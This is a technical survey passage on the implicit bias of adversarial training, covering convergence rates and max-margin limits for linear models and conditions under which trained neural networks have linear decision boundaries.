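Ordinary and ℓ2 adversarial training converge to the same direction, but Li and colleagues show that their speeds can differ greatly. After T steps, the error in the direction is of order 1/ln T for ordinary training. For adversarial training, it can be about 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, if the radius is chosen to suit T.

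The speed-up comes from longer weight vectors. Li and colleagues prove that the part of w perpendicular to the best direction stays bounded, assuming the points nearest the best hyperplane span the input space. The error in the direction of w is roughly the length of this part divided by the length of w, so it shrinks as the weights grow.

A single point at distance γ from the origin shows how ε affects the growth. With exponential loss and small steps, the length of w after t steps is

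ln(1 + (γ − ε)²ηt) / (γ − ε)

| Radius ε, with γ = 1 and ηt = 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of w | 9.2 | 15.6 | 46 | 80 | 10 |

When ε is close to the margin γ, the loss becomes small only once the weight norm is very large, so training keeps increasing the norm. If ε is too close to γ, each step barely increases it. The norm after t steps is largest, at about 0.8√(ηt), when the gap γ − ε is about 2/√(ηt). This growth gives the 1/√T rate.

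The fast rate therefore requires the trainer to know the margin accurately and to choose the radius according to the planned number of steps. With a fixed radius, the length still grows logarithmically, and adversarial training improves the 1/ln T rate only by a constant factor. For an error of 0.01, the bounds of Li and colleagues give about 10⁴ steps for adversarial training with a well-chosen radius and e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ for ordinary training, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

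The loss on unperturbed data also falls much faster, roughly like e^(−√T) instead of 1/T. Much of this gain comes from the longer weight vector, which lowers the loss without moving the hyperplane. Li and colleagues checked the predictions on four points in the plane with margin 1. At ε = 0.95, adversarial training produced a longer weight vector than ordinary training and approached the best direction much faster over 25,000 steps, even though its step size was one tenth as large.

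### Other norms give a mixed margin

For a general ℓp adversary, Li and colleagues prove that the weights converge in direction to the solution of a robust support vector machine:

minimise ‖w‖2 subject to y w·x − ε‖w‖q ≥ 1 at every data point

When the perturbation balls are linearly separable, training a linear model adversarially with gradient descent finds the same hyperplane as an ordinary support vector machine on a dataset that contains every point of every ball. The attack norm determines the shape of the balls, but the margin between them and the hyperplane is measured in the ℓ2 norm because the model is trained with gradient descent.

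The gradient steps explain why training finds this hyperplane. As the weights grow, the factor p shrinks exponentially as a ball's lowest score increases, so the balls nearest the hyperplane dominate the updates. Each update adds the worst points of these balls to w. In the limit, the direction of w is a non-negative combination of those points, which is the optimality condition for the robust support vector machine.

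The problem can also be written with the attack's effect moved into the objective:

minimise ‖w‖2 + λ‖w‖q subject to y w·x ≥ 1 at every data point

Here λ depends on the data and grows with ε. At ε = 0 the solution is the hyperplane with the largest ℓ2 margin. As ε approaches the largest separable radius, the solution approaches the hyperplane with the largest ℓp margin. For values of ε in between, it is a compromise between the two. So if any hyperplane separates all the ℓ∞ balls, ℓ∞ adversarial training finds one that does, but generally not the one with the largest ℓ∞ margin. The linear program described earlier finds that hyperplane.

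### A worked example with two points

Feng and Paudice analyse training on their two-point dataset from earlier, with + points at (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/4. The task is to find a line through the origin with both perturbation squares on its + side.

The weight vector with the largest Euclidean margin points from the origin to the nearest point of the convex hull of the squares. That point is (1/2 − ε, 1/4 − ε) for ε ≤ 1/4 and (1/2 − ε, 0) for larger ε.

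| Radius ε | Nearest point of the hull | Angle of w above the horizontal | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1/2, 1/4) | 26.6° | 0.56 |
| 1/8 | (3/8, 1/8) | 18.4° | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | (1/4, 0) | 0° | 0.25 |
| 3/8 | (1/8, 0) | 0° | 0.125 |

Ordinary training therefore tends to the direction (2, 1)/√5, and adversarial training at ε = 1/4 tends to (1, 0), whose decision boundary is the vertical axis. Both lines classify the two squares correctly at this radius. The first point's ℓ∞ distance is 1.25/3 ≈ 0.417 from the ordinary line and 0.5 from the adversarial one. For radii between these values, only the adversarial line separates the squares.

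The individual steps show why convergence is slow. The first step from zero weights gives w = (η/2, 3η/8), which points 37° above the horizontal. Both weights are positive from then on, so the worst points of the squares are always their lower-left corners, (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). Only the corner at (1/4, 1/4) increases the second weight, w₂.

The lowest scores in the two squares are w₁/4 and (w₁ + w₂)/4. The first weight grows at a rate proportional to e^(−w₁/4), up to a bounded factor, which gives w₁ ≈ 4 ln t. The second grows at a rate proportional to e^(−(w₁ + w₂)/4), or roughly e^(−w₂/4)/t. Adding up 1/t over time gives ln t, so e^(w₂/4) grows like ln t and w₂ ≈ 4 ln ln t. The error in the direction is therefore about w₂/w₁ ≈ ln ln t / ln t, which is 0.19 (about 11°) after a million steps and 0.12 (about 7°) after 10¹² steps.

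The ln ln t factor arises because the radius happens to equal the first point's second coordinate. At other separable radii, the part of w perpendicular to the limiting direction stays bounded, and the error shrinks like 1/ln t. The example still shows that no rate faster than ln ln t / ln t can hold for every dataset and radius.

Feng and Paudice prove that this rate holds for every robustly linearly separable dataset under an ℓ∞ limit, with any constant step size. Li and colleagues' earlier bound was 1/√(ln t) and required step sizes exponentially small in √d. In 3,072 dimensions, e^(−√d) is about 10⁻²⁴, far too small for practical training.

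The new proof tracks the weights' component in the robust max-margin direction. Every worst-case point has a labelled score of at least γ′ in this direction, where γ′ is the Euclidean distance from the hyperplane to the nearest ball. Each step therefore increases this component, however large the step size η is. After t steps, the component is at least (1/γ′) ln(1 + ηγ′²t/2), while the orthogonal component grows no faster than ln ln t.

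### The loss can stay high for any fixed budget

These rates describe what eventually happens on a fixed dataset. Feng and Paudice also prove that no single guarantee on the loss covers all datasets when perturbations are limited in ℓ∞ norm. For any radius ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T > 64/ε, they construct a robustly separable dataset on which the loss after T steps still exceeds a constant that depends only on ε. This holds for every constant step size.

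The dataset is a single point whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other 16T⁴ coordinates are each 1/(4T²). These small coordinates are well below ε, so the best robust classifier has weights (1, 0, …, 0).

Under gradient descent, the small weights oscillate around zero instead of settling there. The first step makes them slightly positive. The ℓ1 norm in the loss then pushes them down by an amount that doesn't shrink as they approach zero, so they overshoot to negative values and later back to positive ones. Each weight is small, but there are so many that their total ℓ1 norm outweighs the progress on the first coordinate. For large steps, the first coordinate adds at most 4ηT to the lowest score, while the others subtract at least ηεT²/2. Tiny steps reduce the oscillations, but then the first weight grows too little in the number of steps allowed.

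On the same dataset, the loss also rises at infinitely many steps, even though it tends to zero. By contrast, Feng and Paudice cite a result that the loss of ordinary training on separable data eventually stops rising, and that a large step size chosen for a budget of T steps can reduce it to about 1/T².

The lower bound has limited practical relevance. Its constant is at most ln(1 + 1/192) ≈ 0.005 when ε = 1, compared with a starting loss of 0.69, and even T = 65 requires about 286 million coordinates. The result rules out a dimension-independent guarantee, but it does not show that training is this slow on data of ordinary size. Under an ℓ2 limit, the norm has a kink only at w = 0, and the bound of Charles and colleagues does not depend on the dimension.

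### The optimiser has its own geometry

The Euclidean distance in these results comes from gradient descent. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to steepest descent, a family of optimisers that measure step length in different norms. Gradient descent uses the ℓ2 norm, while coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, uses the ℓ1 norm.

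For exponential loss and infinitesimally small steps, they prove that steepest descent in the ℓr norm finds the smallest weights in that norm that still separate the balls:

minimise ‖w‖r subject to y w·x − ε‖w‖q ≥ 1 at every data point

If r equals q, the same norm appears in the objective and the constraint, so the radius ε does not affect the hyperplane's direction. The optimiser then finds the hyperplane with the largest ℓp margin even without an adversary. If r and q differ, the direction depends on ε.

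| Optimiser | Adversary | Hyperplane found |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent | ℓ2 | largest ℓ2 margin at every radius |
| gradient descent | ℓ∞ | moves from largest ℓ2 margin to largest ℓ∞ margin as ε grows |
| coordinate descent | ℓ2 | moves from largest ℓ∞ margin to largest ℓ2 margin as ε grows |
| coordinate descent | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ∞ margin at every radius |

In the two-point example, coordinate descent therefore converges to (1, 0) even at ε = 0.

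### What a mismatch costs on new data

All these hyperplanes separate the training balls, but they can differ greatly in robust accuracy on new examples. Tsilivis and colleagues use the term "price of implicit bias" for the robust accuracy lost by using a poorly matched optimiser.

Their bounds assume that some unknown weight vector w* correctly classifies every ball in the data distribution. With n training points and an ℓ∞ adversary, the bound on robust error contains a term proportional to ε‖w*‖1/√n if training favours a small ℓ1 norm, and to ε√d‖w*‖2/√n if it favours a small ℓ2 norm. If w* has weight 1 on 4 of 512 features and 0 on the rest, ‖w*‖1 is 4 and √d‖w*‖2 is about 45, so the term is about 11 times as large for the ℓ2 norm. If all 512 features have weight 1, the two terms are equal.

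The rest of the bound depends on the size of the inputs, so an ℓ1 preference is not always best against an ℓ∞ adversary. The table gives the predictions. Sparse inputs are those with few nonzero entries.

| | Sparse inputs | Dense inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Few features matter | similar at small ε, ℓ1 better as ε grows | ℓ1 better |
| Most features matter | ℓ2 better | similar |

To test these predictions, Tsilivis and colleagues trained linear models on synthetic data with both optimisers. They first used coordinate descent without an adversary to measure the largest ℓ∞ radius at which the perturbation balls are linearly separable, then trained at various fractions of that radius. For each model, they measured how much lower robust accuracy was on new data than on the training set.

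With dense inputs and most features relevant, the two optimisers performed about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the drop was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent. The bounds had predicted similar performance here, so they can miss much of the optimiser's effect. When few features mattered, coordinate descent was already better without an adversary, and its lead widened when the perturbation radius was a quarter of the largest separable radius. As predicted, coordinate descent had no advantage in some cases with sparse inputs and many relevant features.

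The difference in accuracy between the two optimisers is largest at intermediate radii. Near the largest separable radius, so few hyperplanes separate the balls that both optimisers find nearly the same one, and the difference disappears.

Changing how the model represents its weights can have the same effect as changing the optimiser. If each weight is the difference of two squared parameters, as in a diagonal linear network, gradient descent also tends towards solutions with a small ℓ1 norm.

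### Training on a stream of Gaussian data

The max-margin results require a fixed, separable training set. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies training that draws a fresh example from a mixture of two Gaussian classes at every step. These classes overlap, so no hyperplane separates the balls around all possible examples. The paper derives a system of differential equations for the adversarial loss of linear models, including logistic regression, when perturbations are bounded in ℓ2 norm. In high dimensions, the random path of training stays close to the solution of these equations.

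The most explicit result about the final weights is for linear regression, where the model predicts a number and the inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero. If the prediction error on an unperturbed input is r, the worst squared error in the ball is (|r| + ε‖w‖2)². When r is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average is about

s² + 1.6εs‖w‖2 + ε²‖w‖2²

Ridge regression minimises s² + λ‖w‖2² with a fixed λ. The middle term makes adversarial training act like ridge regression with a λ that varies with the ratio ‖w‖2/s. Sabelli shows that if this ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression with the limiting value of λ. These weights have the same general form as the optimal robust weights for Gaussian classes, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ.

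The step size matters more in adversarial training than in ordinary regression. When the targets contain no noise, a suitable constant step size steadily brings the weights closer to the optimum in ordinary training. Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees this for adversarial training.

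## When does training lead a nonlinear network to a linear decision boundary?

A network can classify every perturbation ball correctly without a flat decision boundary, because the boundary only has to separate the + balls from the − balls, and many curved or bent surfaces do. Suppose the + point is at (2, 0), the − point is at (−2, 0), and the adversary can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. The network f(x) = x₁ + ½|x₂| is at least 1 on the + disc and at most −0.88 on the − disc, so it classifies both correctly. Its boundary is a V that bends by 53 degrees at the origin.

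A larger radius doesn't remove this freedom. At ε = 1.99, the boundary must pass through a narrow gap near the origin, but it can go anywhere above and below the discs. The adversarial loss doesn't favour the straight line either, because scaling up the output of any network that is correct on every ball drives the loss to zero. If the boundary is linear, the cause must be the symmetry of the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

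### What symmetry implies for any trained network

Take a two-layer leaky ReLU network without biases, f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x). Since φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z, subtracting the outputs at x and −x leaves a linear function:

f(x) − f(−x) = (1 + α) v·x, where v = a₁w₁ + … + a_mw_m

Now suppose the dataset is symmetric, meaning that for every point x with label y it also contains −x with label −y. The ball around −x is then the mirror image of the ball around x. If the network is correct on every ball, any point x′ in a + ball has f(x′) > 0. Its mirror image −x′ lies in a − ball, so f(−x′) < 0. The difference f(x′) − f(−x′) is positive, and therefore v·x′ > 0. The linear classifier with weights v is thus also correct on every ball.

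This argument holds for every norm, width and training method. It also covers the plain ReLU (α = 0) and some smooth activations, such as the GELU, zΦ(z), for which φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. It proves that a perfectly robust network is accuracy-equivalent to a linear model on symmetric data, but not that the network is boundary-linear. For example, the V-shaped boundary above is not linear, but its network is accuracy-equivalent to a linear model because the two points are symmetric and v lies along the horizontal axis.

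If the network makes mistakes, the linear classifier's robust error is at most twice the network's. When the linear classifier is wrong at a point x′ in the ball of (x, y), the network is wrong at x′ or at −x′, by the identity. So for each ball that the linear classifier gets wrong, the network gets that ball or its mirror image wrong.

A six-point example shows that the factor of two is attainable. The + points are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), the − points are (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 0), and ε = 0.1. The labels alternate in each of the two columns, so any line misclassifies at least one point per column.

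| Classifier | Balls classified correctly |
|---|---|
| best linear classifier | 4 of 6 |
| best two-layer network without biases | 5 of 6 |
| two-layer network with biases | 6 of 6 |
| three-layer network without biases | 6 of 6 |

The function x₁ + 2|x₂| − |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| classifies five of the six balls correctly and fails only on the one at (−1, 0). A two-layer leaky ReLU network can compute it, because φ(z) + φ(−z) is a multiple of |z|. No such network classifies all six correctly, by the factor-of-two bound.

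The argument fails if the hidden units have biases. With b > 0, the difference φ(z + b) − φ(−z + b) has slope 2 near zero and slope 1 + α further out, so it is no longer linear. A bias acts like an extra input fixed at 1, and the mirror image of (x, 1) is (−x, −1), which never occurs as an input. An offset on the output doesn't affect the argument, because it cancels in the subtraction. On the six points, the sum 3x₁ + x₂ takes the values ±2, ±3 and ±4, and a network with biases can apply any piecewise-linear function to this sum. An attack changes the sum by at most 0.4, so the six ranges don't overlap and the network can classify all the balls correctly.

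The argument also fails when the network has an extra layer. The first layer's outputs at x and −x are not negatives of each other, so the identity no longer applies in the second layer. The function |x₁ + |x₂|| − |x₁ − |x₂|| − x₁ needs three layers but no biases, and it classifies all six balls correctly.

Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and equal covariance have the required symmetry. Image classes generally lack it, because inverting every pixel around mid-grey doesn't turn one class into another.

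### Where ordinary training converges

Whether a network's decision boundary becomes linear depends on which solution training reaches. Most results on this question rely on a theorem about homogeneous networks from Lyu and Li's *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019). A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters θ by any c > 0 multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without biases have this property.

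The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Once the total logistic loss is low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly, the direction of θ converges to that of a stationary point of

minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 at every data point

A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be optimal. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, prove that gradient flow reaches a global optimum in fully connected linear networks of any depth. For two-layer ReLU networks, they construct a dataset on which gradient flow has a positive probability of ending at a point that isn't locally optimal.

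*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the convergence theorem to steepest descent in other norms, where the optimiser's norm replaces the ℓ2 norm in the objective. Neither the original theorem nor the extension determines the shape of the decision boundary.

The margin in this problem is the network's output relative to the size of its parameters, not the distance from a data point to the boundary, so a large margin does not guarantee robustness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir identify settings where gradient flow leads two-layer ReLU networks to solutions that are vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though robust networks can fit the same data.

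### Symmetric data lead to a linear network

For two-layer leaky ReLU networks on symmetric, linearly separable data, Lyu and colleagues prove that the global optimum of the margin problem is an exactly linear function. They use the same subtraction as the argument above. They scale the parameters so that ‖θ‖₂ = 1 and replace each unit (a, w) with two units, (a, w)/√2 and (−a, −w)/√2. The norm stays the same, and the new network computes ½(f(x) − f(−x)) = ½(1 + α)v·x. On symmetric data, its lowest labelled score is at least as high as the original network's.

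We can now bound this score. The length of v is at most the sum of |a_j|‖w_j‖₂, which is at most half the sum of a_j² + ‖w_j‖₂², or ½. If γ is the largest ℓ2 margin of any hyperplane through the origin, no network can therefore have a lowest score above (1 + α)γ/4. A network reaches this value only if two conditions hold:

- Every unit with a positive output weight points along the max-margin direction w*, and every unit with a negative one points the opposite way.
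- The two groups have the same total weight.

The network then computes (1 + α)/4 times w*·x, where w* has length 1.

The optimum has a linear boundary, but other stationary points can have nonlinear ones, even on symmetric data. Lyu and colleagues therefore follow all of training from a small random initialisation. While the weights are near zero, so is the output, and every training point has equal influence on the units. On symmetric data, this makes each unit turn either towards the average of yx or directly away from it. The network then behaves like one with only two units, which converge to the linear optimum.

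The argument fails if all m units turn the same way at the start, so the theorem holds with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), which is 50% for two units and 99.8% for ten. How small the initialisation has to be depends on the random draw.

Without symmetry, training can still reach a linear boundary, but a much less robust one than the network could represent. Lyu and colleagues show that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead training to such a boundary. In one example, the original dataset has a + point at (0, 1) and a − point at (0, −1), and the three added + points are at (0, H), (K, h) and (−K, h). If H and K are large enough and h is small enough, gradient flow from a small initialisation converges to a multiple of φ(x₂) with probability 1 − 2^(−m).

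The boundary is then the horizontal axis, which is only h away from two of the points. A network that computes x₂ + |x₁| has a bent boundary at least 0.7 from every point.

### Units that cluster into two directions

Sarussi and colleagues start from the trained weights instead of the symmetry of the data. They fix the output weights at c for k units and −c for the other k. If the first k units all have weight vector w and the other k all have weight vector u, then the boundary is a hyperplane, (w − u)·x = 0, as it was in the earlier example φ(x₁) − φ(x₂).

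Real units cluster only approximately. Let w̄ and ū be the average weight vectors of the two halves, and let r be the largest distance of any unit from its average. Sarussi and colleagues prove that the network makes the same predictions as the linear classifier with weights w̄ − ū wherever

|(w̄ − ū)·x| ≥ 2r‖x‖₂

The two can differ only at inputs that make a small angle with the hyperplane. If r is 1% of the length of w̄ − ū, that angle is at most about 1.1 degrees.

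The same condition gives a robustness certificate for an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x. Let D be the distance from x to the hyperplane and let ρ = 2r/‖w̄ − ū‖₂. The network agrees with the linear classifier throughout the ball if D − ε ≥ ρ(‖x‖₂ + ε). With D = 1, ‖x‖₂ = 20 and ρ = 0.02, this certifies a radius of 0.59, whereas an exactly linear network would have a radius of 1. A small spread in the weights can therefore shrink the certified radius considerably when ‖x‖₂ is large compared with D.

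In the experiments on Gaussian data and on pairs of MNIST digits, the share of training and test points outside the guaranteed region fell to zero when the initial weights were small, but not when they were large. In a two-dimensional example with 100 units, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 led to a straight boundary, while a standard deviation of 30 led to a curved one.

The conditions for a stationary point explain why units cluster. They require each weight vector to have the form

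w_j = a_j × the sum over data points of λ_i y_i φ′(w_j·x_i) x_i

with multipliers λ_i ≥ 0 that are the same for all units. The slope φ′ is 1 or α, depending only on the sign of w_j·x_i. If two units have the same output weight and the same sign at every training point, they must therefore have identical weight vectors.

Sarussi and colleagues call this agreement the *neural agreement regime*. If gradient flow enters it and never leaves, the units in each half converge to a single direction, even if they pointed in very different directions on entry, and the boundary becomes linear. The result extends to networks with biases. However, it assumes that training reaches this regime and stays there, which one can check only by running the training.

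### Nearly orthogonal data

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, replace that assumption with a condition on the data. For n training points, it requires

shortest ‖x_i‖₂² ≥ (3R²/α³) × n × largest |x_i·x_j| over pairs i ≠ j

where R is the ratio of the longest input to the shortest. When the inputs are this close to orthogonal, the other points contribute too little to w_j·x_i to change its sign. Every unit with a positive output weight is then positive on all + points and negative on all − points, and the other units do the reverse. The units therefore agree at every stationary point, and the boundary is linear.

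The theorem holds for any initialisation, and Frei and colleagues also prove that gradient flow always reaches a low enough loss for the convergence theorem to apply. The hyperplane may not have the largest possible ℓ2 margin, but if the two groups of units are equal in size, its margin is at least (1 + α)/2 times the largest possible, or 75% of it when α = 0.5.

For standard Gaussian inputs, the condition requires the dimension d to grow roughly as n², where n is the number of points. At α = 0.5, it requires more than 300,000 dimensions for ten points. In 3,072 dimensions, it usually holds for two points and usually fails for three. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a linear boundary may also appear on larger datasets.

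When the condition does hold, the boundary is linear even if the true rule is not. Frei and colleagues describe four noisy clusters centred at μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are orthogonal and equally long. The first two clusters are labelled + and the others −. In high enough dimensions, the trained network fits every training point but has 50% test error, as every linear classifier does on this distribution.

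These proofs depend on the leaky ReLU having a positive slope everywhere, and Frei and colleagues conjecture that the boundary may not be linear for the plain ReLU. Some results cover the plain ReLU for special data. Lyu and colleagues cite a theorem of Pellegrini and Biroli that hinge-loss training on unlimited data leads to a linear classifier if the probability density of the inputs depends only on their distance from the origin.

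Frei and colleagues also trained two-layer ReLU networks with biases and 512 hidden units on CIFAR-10. They measured the stable rank of the first-layer weights, which is roughly the number of input directions the network responds to. The stable rank never fell below 74 with the default initialisation, but it fell to 3.25 with an initialisation 50 times smaller, and accuracy was nearly the same. A low stable rank doesn't make the decision boundary linear, because a boundary can bend within two dimensions.

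### Adversarial training of deep linear and homogeneous networks

The theorems so far on what training converges to all concern ordinary, non-adversarial training. Li and colleagues analysed adversarial training of single-layer models and named deep linear networks as a natural next case. These networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation in between, so their decision boundary is always a hyperplane and training determines only which one.

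In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv and Zhu (2022) prove that when a deep linear network is adversarially trained by gradient descent on linearly separable data, the product of its weight matrices converges to the max-margin direction of the unperturbed dataset.

This matches the single-layer result for an ℓ2 adversary, but under an exact ℓ∞ attack, the hyperplane that a single-layer model finds depends on ε.

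Lv and Zhu also extend the analysis to nonlinear homogeneous networks, without assuming that the data are linearly separable. In these networks, adversarial training favours a large margin on the adversarial examples. This helps explain why it moves the boundary away from the data, but the boundary can still be curved.

Feng and Paudice cite a later analysis by Lyu and Zhu (2025) that assumes robust linear separability. According to Feng and Paudice, both this analysis and the 2022 paper need step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

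The homogeneity assumption also excludes many practical architectures. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports that the implicit bias of non-homogeneous networks, such as ResNets, is poorly understood even for ordinary training.

### A robustness guarantee for leaky ReLU networks

*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves a guarantee for two-layer leaky ReLU networks of any width, with any bounded initialisation. Training updates only the hidden layer and uses a fresh example at each step. In the paper's notation, ν is the ℓ2 radius of the perturbation ball and ε is the target error. The guarantee assumes that every input has length at most R and that some hyperplane through the origin separates the whole distribution with ℓ2 margin γ > ν.

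Mianjy and Arora change the attack used in training. PGD normally maximises the logistic loss, which is almost flat when the network classifies an example correctly with high confidence, so the attack has little gradient to follow there. They maximise −ln(1 + e^(y f(x))) instead, which is steep in that region. This lets them prove that PGD finds a strong attack whenever a sufficiently strong one exists. In their experiments, the change made little difference to the trained networks' performance.

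The number of training steps is of order

1/((γ − ν)²ε²)

with the slope α held fixed. The factor γ − ν arises in the same way as in the bound of Charles and colleagues for linear models. For a linear network with R = 1, γ = 0.2, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 6.2 million steps for an expected robust error of at most 10%.

For nonlinear networks, the guarantee covers a weaker measure, the β-robust error. With the hidden weights rescaled to norm 1, an example counts as an error only if some perturbation pushes its labelled score below −β. The theorem requires β ≥ 2(1 − α)κ√m ν, where the output weights are ±κ and m is the number of hidden units. When α = 1, the activation is linear and β can be zero, so the guarantee covers the usual robust error.

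For smaller slopes α, the slack β is large. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length ν can change the rescaled network's output by at most κ√m ν. If α is ½ or less, β is at least κ√m ν, so an example can count as an error only if the network already misclassifies it without an attack. For typical leaky ReLU slopes, such as 0.01 or 0.1, the bound doesn't show how well correctly classified examples resist attack. Mianjy and Arora can make β arbitrarily small by shrinking κ, but this shrinks all the scores by the same factor.

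The guarantee on robust error has slack because the attack is approximate. The bound on the number of training steps holds for any attack that stays inside the perturbation ball, so an exact attack would remove the slack.

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data doesn't require a nonlinear network, because a linear classifier can be robust on it. Their result shows that training can succeed despite the network's nonlinearity, but it doesn't establish the shape of the decision boundary.

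| Source | Training | Main assumption | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | ordinary | symmetric, separable data, small initialisation | linear boundary |
| Sarussi and colleagues | ordinary | units agree from some time on | linear boundary |
| Frei and colleagues | ordinary | nearly orthogonal data | linear boundary |
| Lv and Zhu | adversarial | deep linear network, separable data | which hyperplane |
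| Lv and Zhu | adversarial | nonlinear homogeneous network | tendency to a large margin on adversarial examples |
| Mianjy and Arora | adversarial | margin γ above the radius ν | low robust error, with slack unless the network is linear |

### Do the linear-boundary theorems hold for balls?

The ordinary-training theorems do not apply to a dataset that contains every point of every ball, because they require near-orthogonal data. Two points in the same small ball around x have an inner product of about ‖x‖₂², which is far larger than near-orthogonality allows.

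The conclusion is false for adversarial training at some radii. Ten orthogonal inputs of length 1, five in each class, satisfy the condition of Frei and colleagues, so ordinary training on them gives a linear boundary. No hyperplane separates them with an ℓ2 margin above 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, but the inputs are √2 apart, so the balls around them stay disjoint up to a radius of about 0.71. A wide enough two-layer network without biases can classify all the balls correctly at any radius below that. Between 0.32 and 0.71, adversarial training can therefore reach zero loss only with a nonlinear boundary.

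The clustering argument may still apply at smaller radii. If adversarial training converges to a stationary point of the margin problem for the balls, each weight vector is a weighted sum of attacked points. Units with the same output weight and the same signs at those points must again be identical. In the ten-point example with α = 0.5 and equal numbers of positive and negative units, each unit of the ordinarily trained network does not change sign within any ball up to ε = 0.2. Units can therefore have matching signs at the attacked points when the radius is small, but adversarial training also changes their weights, so the signs may not keep matching.

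Symmetry carries over to perturbation balls much better. If the data points are symmetric, so is the set of all points in their balls, and the doubling argument works unchanged for this infinite set. If the balls are also linearly separable, the two-layer leaky ReLU network with the largest worst-case margin, relative to the size of its parameters, is exactly linear. Its decision boundary is the hyperplane that adversarial training of a single-layer linear model finds.

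Proving that adversarial training reaches this optimum is harder. In ordinary training from small weights, the units at first evolve almost independently. In adversarial training, they influence one another from the start, because an attack depends on the direction of the network's gradient with respect to the input, which doesn't become negligible when the weights are small. The network also isn't yet an odd function, so the attacks on x and −x may not be mirror images. The attacked points can then be asymmetric during training even when the balls are symmetric, a case that the convergence proof of Lyu and colleagues doesn't cover.

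## When do a network's design or scale make it act as a linear model?

A ReLU network with a limit on the size of its weights must be linear if it is as steep as that limit allows at almost every input. A large network with random hidden weights has nearly the same errors on Gaussian data as a linear model with added noise. A very wide network that stays close to its starting weights is linear in its parameters, but its decision boundary can still be curved. None of these results requires the perturbation balls to be linearly separable.

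### Networks with a limited slope

A function f is K-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance r never changes the output by more than Kr. To make a network 1-Lipschitz for ℓ2 distances, designers can give each layer's weight matrix a spectral norm of at most 1, so it never lengthens a vector, and use activations with slopes between −1 and 1, such as the ReLU.

Such a network comes with a robustness certificate. If f(x) = 0.3, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.3 can change the sign of the output. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses the version for networks with one score per class. A prediction is then certified at radius ε if the highest score exceeds every other by more than √2 ε, because the difference between two scores can change by up to √2 times the perturbation's length. At the paper's usual radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, the gap must exceed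 about 0.2.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, consider networks with a single output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and monotone 1-Lipschitz activations applied to each unit separately. They prove that such a network is linear if its gradient has ℓ2 length 1 at almost every input.

The proof writes the gradient at x as a product,

∇f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} … D₁ W₁

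where each W is a weight matrix and each D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes at x. No factor can lengthen a vector, so a product of length 1 means that no factor shortens it either. The last matrix, W_L, is a single row of weights, and D_{L−1} multiplies each of them by a slope between 0 and 1 (for increasing activations). The row keeps its length only if every unit with a nonzero output weight has slope 1. Those units then act linearly, so W_L W_{L−1} can replace the last two layers, and the same argument applies one layer further down. Repeating it removes every activation.

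Each step uses only the gradient at x, so the argument also holds at individual inputs. Wherever the gradient has length 1, it equals the same vector, W_L W_{L−1} … W₁. A ReLU network under this constraint can therefore reach the maximum slope in only one direction.

### Why certificates favour linear networks

The certificate |f(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary. The two are equal only if the output changes at the maximum rate along the entire shortest path to the boundary. Training for large certificates therefore favours a gradient of length 1 along these paths. In a constrained ReLU network, the certificates at several points can all be exact only if the shortest paths are parallel, as they are when the boundary is a hyperplane.

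The three points −1 (+), 0 (−) and 1 (+) show how the constraint can reduce certificates. The function |x| − 0.5 has slope 1 or −1 everywhere and gives each point a certificate of 0.5, the largest possible. A constrained two-layer ReLU network can compute only half of this function, |x|/2 − 0.25, which gives each point a certificate of 0.25.

No two-layer network with monotone activations can give all three points a certificate above 0.25. If all three have a certificate of at least c, then f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) is at least 4c. A unit with input weight w_j and output weight a_j adds at most |a_j w_j| to this expression, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these contributions sum to at most 1, so 4c ≤ 1.

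The smaller network has the same decision boundary as |x| − 0.5, so the constraint has halved the certificates without affecting robustness. More generally, scaling down a ReLU network's weights, and its biases to match, multiplies the output by a positive number, which doesn't move the decision boundary. The constraint therefore still allows every boundary a ReLU network can have, and a robust network becomes linear only if it must also have the full slope almost everywhere.

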